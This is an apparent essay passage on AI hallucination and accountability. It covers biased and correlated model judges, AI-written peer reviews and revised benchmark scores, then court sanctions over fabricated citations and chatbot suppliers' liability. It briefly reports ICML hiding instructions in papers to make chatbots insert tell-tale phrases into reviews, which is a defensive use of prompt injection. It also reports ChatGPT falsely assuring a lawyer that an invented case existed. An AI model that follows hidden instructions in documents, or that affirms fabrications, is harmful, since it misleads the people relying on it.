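Human ratings are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an influential early test, found that GPT-4 matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But a judge that matches people's preferences will also favor flattering and polished answers, as people do. Comparing judges with people who have checked the facts, as the HalluHard researchers did, is more informative.

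Model judges can disagree widely. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences, that flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 191 of the flagged pairs had the wrong human choice or some other fault. At least two of three model judges agreed on 118 of these 191, and all three agreed on only 38. On *ImageNet-Hard*, two model judges' estimates of the share of wrong labels ranged from 37% to 58%, while the estimate from human labels was 36%.

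A judge may also favour its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this preference tended to be. A developer who trains a model on verdicts from a closely related judge may therefore reinforce a style and mistake the result for progress.

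Using another company's model should reduce that bias, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

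Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and the second is used to check the first. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and they would pick the same wrong option on about a third of those. The checker would then endorse a wrong answer on about 1 question in 300. But if the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it endorses a wrong answer on 3 questions in 100, nine times as often.

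Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In the HH-RLHF audit, the tested models disagreed with the human choice on 73% to 83% of the errors confirmed by a judge, and on 87% to 95% of those on which all three judges agreed. This could be because the people were wrong, or because the models share a preference that people don't have.

Models are still useful for finding suspicious items, as long as people make the final decision. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that 81% of the items its statistical method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* used models to find doubtful labels, then had people judge them independently, with a two-thirds majority deciding. It also recommends checking a random sample of unflagged items to find mistakes the models missed.

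### Peer reviews written with AI

The papers reporting these results go through peer review, and some reviewers now use AI to write their reviews. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Pangram Labs classified about 21% of some 76,000 reviews as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells detection software, so its estimate needs independent confirmation.

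ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the review. After Pangram's findings, its organisers said they would use automated tools to look for breaches. In 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in submitted papers that would make a chatbot put particular phrases into a review. They then rejected 497 papers whose authors had used AI to review other papers after promising not to.

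The hidden phrases caught people who had given the paper to a chatbot and copied its output, but they didn't show whether the reviews were wrong. A reviewer might use AI and check every point, or write a poor review without it. A more serious concern is that authors and reviewers may consult similar models. If an author's chatbot misses a flaw in a proof, a reviewer's chatbot may well miss it too, and the conference would treat the two opinions as independent.

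### Who corrects the grader

Someone has to be able to find a grader's mistakes and get them fixed. Epoch published the number of problems it corrected and removed, and kept the old version available, so readers can see why the scores changed. But most of the problems are private, which stops models from memorising them and outsiders from checking them. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions. Anyone can audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, but any developer can also train on them.

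Finding an error also achieves little if the people who run the benchmark don't respond. A comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported the problem to the project and got no reply. If people use a benchmark to choose products, its maintainers should offer a way to contest scores and publish their decisions.

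Companies that publish scores should also explain their changes. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra from 3 September with the version online the next day.

| | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
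| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The changes to Fable's mathematics score look large because the private part of that tier has only 41 problems. The three figures correspond to 36, 32 and 34 right answers. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Some changes helped its competitors, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. The record therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI manipulated the results, though readers on the first evening saw Astra with half its original hallucination rate and a larger lead in mathematics.

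Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are still adjusting models and test settings just before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. To interpret the hallucination rate, readers would also need the number of test items, which Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out is missing from Astra's technical documentation. The difference between 2% and 4.2% would be about two answers on a test with 100 items and 220 on one with 10,000.

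## The duty to check in courts, research and consultancy

People who run a benchmark can ignore error reports without breaking any rule. Lawyers have less freedom, because anyone who signs a court filing vouches for what it cites. Researchers and consultants also put their names on documents that other people rely on, though under looser rules.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because he had filed it too late. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) describes how Mata's lawyers responded.

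Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". When he typed requests such as "show me more cases", it made up cases. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had looked it over for style and grammar but hadn't read any of the cases.

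Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cited cases. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. The judge couldn't find the cases either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. In April 2023 the lawyers submitted excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. One supposed ruling, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins with the death of George Varghese, then discusses Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It also cites other cases that don't exist.

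At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. In May he cited this exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. In June he said that he had already suspected the case was fake and that the same reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the conflicting explanations as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself, a much better check than asking the chatbot, and couldn't find it.

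Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake ruling. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role".

Those rules don't make every error punishable. Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure requires an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. When a judge raises a breach on his own initiative, as Castel did, he must also find bad faith, so sloppy research alone wouldn't have justified sanctions. But LoDuca had made no inquiry, and Schwartz had ignored strong signs that the cases were fake. In Duff's terms, LoDuca's signature made him answerable for every citation, but his liability depended on what he had done to check them. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted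 the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### Lawyers and their managers

The firm shared the fine in *Mata* because Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' breaches. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the Divisional Court in London asked more directly what managers should do. A barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute with a local council. In a second case before the court, 18 of the 45 authorities a solicitor cited didn't exist. He had relied on his client's research.

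The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on other people's research have the same duty. It decided against contempt proceedings and referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* notes that the court also stressed leadership, training and regulation across the profession. The court thought guidance alone was insufficient, so it told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures and warned that it would ask at future hearings whether they had. A manager who gives a reviewer 20 minutes to check 40 references would struggle to show that they had taken such measures.

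Wealthy firms make these errors too. According to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-grossing firms in the United States, wrote an emergency letter to a New York court in April 2026 about a bankruptcy motion with 42 AI-generated fabrications. In June, a tribunal in Ontario ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs over a written argument drafted with Grok. Several lawyers can be liable in the same matter, as in a 2026 Mississippi case where the court sanctioned all four.

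The penalty often depends on what lawyers do after someone points out an error. Legalytics reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* and argues that whether a lawyer discloses and corrects the error or deflects blame for it may make the difference between a reprimand and a suspension. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer's papers cited 23 fake cases, many of them after he had learned of the problem. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate, a rate that might look respectable on a benchmark but leaves opponents and judges to deal with the other 10%. The court was unimpressed and fined him $5,000 for the fake citations.

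### What the court records show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of these cases. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The list leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those in disputes that the parties settled without a ruling. Even so, Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

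Looking up a case name catches only some errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because they are harder to spot.

Penalties are usually modest. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) searched the descriptions in Charlotin's database and found that about 28% of incidents had led to warnings and 19% to fines. Most of the 51 US fines were below $5,000, though a few exceeded $20,000. Professional discipline is rarer. In early September 2026, fewer than 160 of the database's 2,022 decisions had a disciplinary outcome, partly because most of the people in the database aren't lawyers and have no licence to lose.

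### Certification, disclosure and bans

Some courts require lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule that filings must include verification that the authorities cited exist and are cited accurately. Such a rule applies however the error arose, so the court doesn't have to establish whether anyone used AI. But it adds little to the duties lawyers already have. LoDuca had sworn that his filing was true, yet it cited cases that didn't exist.

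*Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors* describes another judge's standing order, which combines certification with a near-ban on AI. The order requires a lawyer or paralegal to check every citation and bars AI from legal research, except for the AI built into Westlaw, Lexis, FastCase and Bloomberg. One lawyer certified that he had complied and then filed a brief citing cases that didn't exist. The exception is also risky, since tools of this kind hallucinated in the Stanford tests. The checking requirement matters more than the ban because a lawyer could obey the ban and still get a wrong answer.

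Since late 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required people to disclose AI-generated content in the documents they submit. Disclosure can help a judge decide which filings to examine closely, but it becomes less useful as AI use becomes normal, and it would no longer help if nearly every filing carried it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

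Certification is the best of these approaches because it concerns the accuracy of the filing, but courts shouldn't rely on the signature alone. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers free tools for comparing citations with real court records. A court could check every new filing this way and return those with citations it can't match. That would catch most invented cases before an opponent had to pay a lawyer to look for them, though it wouldn't catch a real case cited for something it doesn't say.

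### People without lawyers

Self-represented people account for 60% of the US cases, according to Legal Reader. In the United Kingdom, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to self-represented people and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Finding that out would require knowing how many filings each group prepares with AI.

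Rule 11 applies to unrepresented people as well as lawyers, but an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances" can be less thorough for someone without legal training. Courts have varied widely in how they treat unrepresented people. Charlotin's database includes a Maine case in which the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's fees and costs. In a Western Australian case, the court noted that the cited authorities didn't exist and dismissed the appeal on its merits, but imposed no further penalty.

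It seems fair to expect anyone to check that a case exists, since free tools can do this in minutes. Judging whether a ruling supports an argument is much harder without legal training, and a court that punished laypeople for getting this wrong would mostly be punishing them for not having a lawyer. Banning AI would take away help that many of them can't get elsewhere. In *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin told Ochsner that AI has improved access to justice, even though many of the hallucinated citations come from people representing themselves.

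### Opponents who don't notice

Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases because they had good reason to read them, but opposing lawyers don't always catch fabrications. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyer hadn't noticed the fabrications before the court did.

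This treatment of opponents is sensible. They didn't make the false claims, so they shouldn't pay for them, but a court needn't reward them for work they didn't do. Fining them for failing to check would require lawyers to audit the other side's filings at their own clients' expense. It would also weaken the signer's reason to check, because the other side would share the duty.

### Invented references in accepted papers

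Academic papers, unlike court filings, have no opponent who is paid to look for errors in them. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of the 4,841 accepted papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its program searches for each reference online and flags any it can't match, and people then check the flagged ones. Some of the references were entirely made up, while others gave the wrong authors or an altered title for a real paper.

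GPTZero had a product to promote, and people also made mistakes in references before chatbots existed. But several reviewers had read each of these papers, and the papers were still accepted. The number of references helps explain why. If the papers averaged 50 references, there were about 242,000, and checking each for five minutes would take about 20,000 hours. A reviewer would have to open about 2,400 references, on average, to find one of the 100 fakes.

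Since 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has held that an AI tool can't be an author and that authors are fully responsible for anything it contributes. arXiv, the main repository for computer science and physics papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, took the same position that year. ICLR let authors use AI for its 2026 conference if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It warned that it could reject papers that broke these rules. These policies resemble the courts' rules, but conferences and journals can't fine anyone. Their main penalties are rejection, retraction and telling the author's employer.

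Authors should have read the works they cite, so they have little excuse for a false reference, and usually little excuse for a real one that doesn't support their claim. Reviewers can reasonably be expected to check the few citations the argument depends on. Publishers should check that every reference exists, which they can automate cheaply, as HalluHard's judging program shows. A person would still have to check the flagged references, because some real works are hard to find online.

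An invented reference matters more when the argument depends on it. NeurIPS's organisers said that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, which is true of an experiment that doesn't depend on the reference. In *Mata*, Schwartz's argument depended on the invented rulings. A survey of earlier work is closer to that case, because the works it cites are its evidence.

The problem may shrink as models improve. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. They almost never cited nonexistent works, even when given prompts that had exposed earlier models' faults. But Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, cautioned that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023. He thinks this is probably due to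 wider use of language models, including older ones.

### A partial refund in Australia

A consultancy's duty to check comes mainly from its contract. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the federal employment department a report on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The fee was about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which removed 14 of the 141 references and disclosed the use of a generative AI model.

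The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. This is possible, but Deloitte needed other evidence for any claim that relied on the 14 references, and any of them that supported no claim made the report look better researched than it was.

Deloitte had the main duty to check, but the department paid for the report and published it without catching the errors. A client often hires consultants because it lacks the time or expertise to do the work itself, so it may struggle to verify the result. It can still look up the references, as Rudge did. A contract could require the consultancy to supply a copy of each source with the relevant passage marked, which would make a false reference obvious and a misleading one easier to find.

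The publicity didn't end such errors in the industry. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) reported that KPMG, another of the world's largest consultancies, had published hallucinations in a report about AI.

### Who checked and who paid

In *Mata*, at NeurIPS and at Deloitte, the people responsible for a document put it out without checking it properly, and somebody else found the errors. Avianca's lawyers checked because their client stood to gain, and GPTZero because it wanted to demonstrate its product. Rudge had no duty to check Deloitte's report, and couldn't have done so if the department hadn't published it. Many consultancy reports stay private, so their errors are less likely to be found than those in a court filing.

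The people who did the checking were not necessarily compensated for it. Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm paid their $5,000 penalty to the court, and Avianca's lawyers never asked for their own costs. Deloitte's refund went to the department. Judges, readers and other researchers cannot reclaim the time they spend on false references.

### Whether sanctions reduce errors

The number of new court cases has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Part of this decline is probably due to delays in finding decisions. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, but the November figures put 1,406 cases before April and 435 in the second quarter. If those 435 were spread evenly over the quarter, about 175 cases decided by 17 May weren't yet in the database. The counts for the latest quarters are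 therefore likely to grow as well, and the decline may be smaller than it looks.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and the reported drop in invented academic references fits that explanation. The years after *Mata* also give little support to the idea that publicity is enough to prevent such mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had expected the story to "inoculate" lawyers against them, and calls that expectation naive. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells legal software, counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026.

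Sanctions may have prevented some cases even though these counts rose. Lawyers' use of AI grew quickly over the same period, so the rate of errors per filing could have fallen while the total increased. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar courts with different penalties, or the same court before and after a new rule, and allow for changes in AI use.

A rough calculation suggests that fines alone are a weak incentive. Suppose checking a brief costs $500 of a lawyer's time, and an error would bring a $5,000 fine. The fine alone makes checking worthwhile only if an unchecked brief has more than a 10% chance of incurring it. About 19% of recorded incidents led to fines, so more than half of all unchecked briefs would have to end up in the database to exceed that threshold. Lawyers have stronger reasons to check, such as their duty to the client and the damage to their reputation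 when a judge names them in a ruling. But those reasons motivate only people who realise they need to check, and Schwartz claimed he hadn't realised this.

### For and against strict personal responsibility

Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, tells lawyers to treat every AI-generated document as a draft from a clerk on their first day, and to check each citation and argument. The best reason for this rule is that the lawyer who signs the document is the last person who can stop a false claim before it reaches a judge, and knows what depends on it. The rule also works without anyone having to find out how the model produced the error. If lawyers could excuse themselves by blaming the tool, careless ones would do so, and clients would have nobody to hold responsible for the claim.

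The main objection is that a fine changes one lawyer's habits and leaves the sources of the error in place. Schwartz's firm had poor access to federal cases, and ChatGPT invented rulings when asked for them. Castel noted that the firm had since expanded its research subscription and arranged training, which probably did more to prevent a repeat than the $5,000 fine. Strict responsibility can also lead to penalties out of proportion to the fault. EDRM's *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026) discusses a Florida disciplinary case and argues that sanctions should reflect intent, culpability and harm. It also warns that misleading summaries of such cases can make lawyers overcorrect.

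These arguments are compatible if holding one party responsible for a document doesn't make the others less responsible. Schwartz and LoDuca would have been just as answerable if the court had also questioned the firm's managers, as *Ayinde* now requires in England. A claim against the company that supplied the chatbot wouldn't excuse them either. The signer should have to show that every cited source exists and that they have read the passages they rely on. The employer should have to show that it gave them the time and access to do so. A court or publisher that can check references automatically should do it before anyone else has to read the document.

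## When the supplier of the system is liable

A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing can't excuse it by blaming the chatbot, but someone harmed by a chatbot's answer may have a claim against the company that supplies the chatbot. The claimant has to fit the harm into an existing type of claim and meet that type's requirements, which involve more than proving that the answer was false.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Must the company be at fault? |
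|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (Canada) | The company owed the claimant a duty of care and made a misleading statement, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by it | Yes |
| Defamation (United States) | A false statement of fact about the claimant reached someone else and, in most cases, did harm | Yes, and a public figure must show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth |
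| Injunction to protect reputation (Germany) | The company itself made an untrue, damaging statement and may repeat it | No |
| Product liability (European Union) | A defect in a product caused an injury or another kind of damage that the law covers | No |

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

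In the small-claims decision that followed, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found each element of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer. The chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and wouldn't have flown at short notice knowing that the full fare applied.

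Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

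Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88, but two addition errors in the decision each reduced them by C$10.

Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada decision came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company with a clear term might do better. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a generative model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. An airline knows its own refund policy and can test its chatbot against it, which is a good reason to hold companies to what their chatbots say about the companies' prices and terms, even if another company trained the model.

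### Why Walters lost

Defamation law protects the people a chatbot's answer is about, even if they have never used the chatbot. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to ChatGPT, the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters, who had no part in the case, sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* identifies three independent grounds for the ruling.

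The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement can be defamatory under Georgia law only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason considered how a reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), and had told him that it couldn't open the link he had given it. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and about ChatGPT's errors, and he established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

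The warnings and Riehl's own disbelief supported each other, so the ruling doesn't establish that warnings would be enough if a reader believed the answer. His disbelief is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he became certain the answer was false only after further research. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) considers whether warnings will count as much in later cases. They may well count for less as companies advertise more reliable models.

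The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT when it knew the system would produce falsehoods. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's reply that this argument would make OpenAI liable for any mistaken output, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Cason's finding that nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing this particular output would probably be false.

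The third ground was damage. Walters conceded that he had suffered none, and he hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction.

A claimant has a stronger case if it lost business because readers believed the answer. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that has sued Google over an AI Overview, says customers cancelled contracts because of it. The case is also stronger if the claimant told the supplier about the error before suing, because a supplier that leaves a false statement in place after a warning can no longer say it had no way of knowing.

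### A chatbot's evidence against its maker

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a white supremacist. To try to prove malice, he also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and he cites the chatbot's own output as his source.

On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let conservative activist Starbuck's defamation suit against Google continue (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). She called the theory sensational but wouldn't dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses the theory as a new way to prove actual malice.

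The ruling doesn't make Google liable, because at this stage a judge decides only whether a claim could succeed. Bard's account of its developers' motives is also poor evidence, since a chatbot may misdescribe even how it does arithmetic. Starbuck will need stronger evidence, such as internal documents that show what Google's staff knew and did.

### Google's own words in Munich

A German court went much further in its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026). In January, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher's name. People who ran that search saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher and a related company of subscription traps and other dubious practices. The system had confused them with unrelated businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention either company.

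The publishers didn't have to prove fault, because they wanted an injunction, not damages. The main dispute was whether the statements were Google's own. The court held that they were, because the overview used its own words and structure and made connections that weren't on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

German courts usually require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, since it can't check the whole web. The Munich court decided that this protection didn't apply because Google could compare its overview with the source pages. The judges didn't settle whether Google had to do this before anyone complained. The publishers had complained on 2 February, first to an email address that Google said couldn't handle the matter, then through its online form. A similar overview still appeared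 on 10 February.

The court also noted that, without a claim against Google, the publishers might have no claim against anyone, since the owners of the linked pages hadn't made the false statements.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper, and said the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reports research in which only about 1% of users clicked on a summary's links.

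Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction. The court rejected some of the publishers' objections, including one to a claim about a debt-collection company, because they hadn't shown the claim was false. The judgment isn't final, and ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that Google will appeal. The company still says that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

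Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair-competition case. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the judges saw AI search summaries as summaries of other people's websites, not as the operator's own commercial communication. The firm thinks this better reflects how AI search works and warns that the Munich approach could lead companies to restrict their systems too much.

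The two cases involved different areas of law, so a higher court could accept both results. The Berlin view suits a summary that stays close to its sources. It is much less convincing when the summary contains an accusation that does not appear in any of its sources, because no other website's owner can be held responsible for it.

### Correcting a fact that isn't stored as one

The Munich publishers couldn't rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it protects people, not companies. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. People can also demand a correction.

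The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it by blocking everything about him. The second, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT invented a story that he had murdered his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model.

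Whether blocking counts as correction depends partly on what the model stores. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't contain personal data as such, so people's data-protection rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the more cautious view that whether a model is anonymous has to be decided case by case.

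A model, unlike a database, may give a different wrong birthday each time someone asks, so there may be no single wrong date to correct. If a model invents a murder involving someone, reliably blocking the claim gives that person what they need, because there is no true version to replace it with. The regulator should test the block with reworded questions and in other languages, because the claim can still appear if the block works for only one wording.

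A wrong birthday is different because a true answer exists. Blocking every answer about the person also removes accurate information, which looks more like erasure than correction. The company could instead supply the right date, look it up, or have the model say that it doesn't know. The GDPR requires only reasonable steps, so it may not require retraining a large model to fix one birthday. But a company that can add a web search can't claim to be unable to stop giving the wrong date.

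### What European product law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

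The list of damage covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and professional data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. It also wouldn't cover the cost of Moffatt's fare, the damage to Walters's reputation or the Munich publishers' lost trade.

Bad medical advice is closer to what the Directive covers. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. An EU claimant with the same injury would have suffered a kind of harm the Directive covers, but under its recitals, information isn't a product.

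In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court ruled against a woman injured by following a newspaper's health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong answer is also just information. The claimant could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, whereas a newspaper only carries advice. The claimant's argument seems stronger to me, but courts don't have to accept it.

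Under the Directive, a supplier is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is weak for hallucination, because developers publish their own error rates. The proofs about one-off facts suggest that some errors in base models are unavoidable, but that doesn't make them undiscoverable.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with financial or reputational losses therefore still depend on national rules, which can differ considerably.

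### Accuracy and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their developers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively, which includes staying alert to automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Human reviewers need much the same conditions to be useful, though the Act doesn't specify a review time per document.

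Companies don't have to meet these duties yet, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties also won't cover many ordinary errors. For example, a system that helps a judge research the law counts as high-risk, but the chatbot a lawyer uses to write a brief generally doesn't.

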